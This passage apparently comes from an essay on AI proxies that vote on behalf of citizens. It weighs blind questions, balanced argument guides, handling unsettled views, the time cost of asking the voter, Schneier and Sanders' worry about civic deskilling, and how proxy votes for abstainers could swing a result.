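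To prevent this, the proxy can ask a blind question, which Ruth answers before she sees the guess. A builder can also measure the effect by showing the guess first to a randomly chosen half of the voters and comparing their replies with those of the other half. That comparison can't distinguish people who approved the guess without thinking from people it persuaded. Asking the same voters again some weeks later, without the guess, would show whether the influence lasted.

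Blind questions don't remove the influence of wording, and they may still record a view that Ruth has just made up. Giving her arguments from both sides first makes it less likely that one recent thought decides her answer. Schneier and Sanders point out that nonpartisan guides already do this for ballot measures, but often take several dense pages per question. A proxy could shorten them, though a biased summary would bring back the problem. Randomizing the order of the arguments for each voter would at least stop one side from always coming first.

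### Leaving unsettled issues to the voter

Arguments take time to read, so the proxy should offer them mainly when Ruth's view is unsettled. It can start by letting her say that she hasn't thought about the issue. In Zaller and Feldman's survey, 38% of the least politically aware respondents gave no opinion when the question explicitly allowed it, compared with 4% when it didn't. The two versions differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that many people will give an opinion if the form seems to require one. The proxy can also ask about the same measure in different words two weeks apart, and treat the issue as unsettled if her answers conflict.

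For an unsettled issue, a quick question may be worth less than the time it takes. Suppose Ruth would lose 15 minutes from a vote that differs from her considered view. The proxy's guess has a 50% chance of matching that view, her quick answer 60%, and her answer after reading a short guide 90%:

| What the proxy does | Time she spends | Expected cost of a wrong vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on its own guess | 0 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
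| Asks for a quick answer | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Asks after she reads a guide | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

If she doesn't want to read the guide, the proxy could leave that measure blank instead of inventing a view for her.

A deeper objection is that people form political views by taking part in politics. Schneier and Sanders raise it themselves in their AI Frontiers essay. They draw on Aristotle's idea of democracy as a form of self-realisation and argue that education, discussion and debate create preferences that would not otherwise exist for an AI to discover. If people come to believe the AI's version of their preferences, they may lose their own convictions and drift towards more extreme views. Schneier and Sanders also write that we probably would not accept forgetting how to govern ourselves, even if we might accept forgetting how to drive once cars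 drive themselves.

The objection also concerns accuracy. In the 1987 survey, politically aware people generally mentioned more considerations, and other studies that Zaller and Feldman cite found that their answers were more stable. If years of relying on a proxy made Ruth less engaged, the proxy would have fewer and less stable answers to learn from. No experiment described here has followed users long enough to show whether this happens.

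The strength of the objection depends on what people would do without a proxy. Many voters skip obscure measures or guess, and Schneier and Sanders note that turnout is often lower among poorer people. A proxy that explains both sides and asks for a decision could increase participation for someone who would have guessed. The benefit is much less clear if the proxy votes on behalf of people who would have abstained.

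Suppose 80,000 people in the county vote for themselves and 52% of them support the pause, giving it a majority of 3,200. The other 20,000 have no settled view and would have stayed at home. If their proxies vote instead, and a shared model default leads 60% of the proxies to vote no, the pause loses by 800 votes because of votes cast for people who never considered the question.
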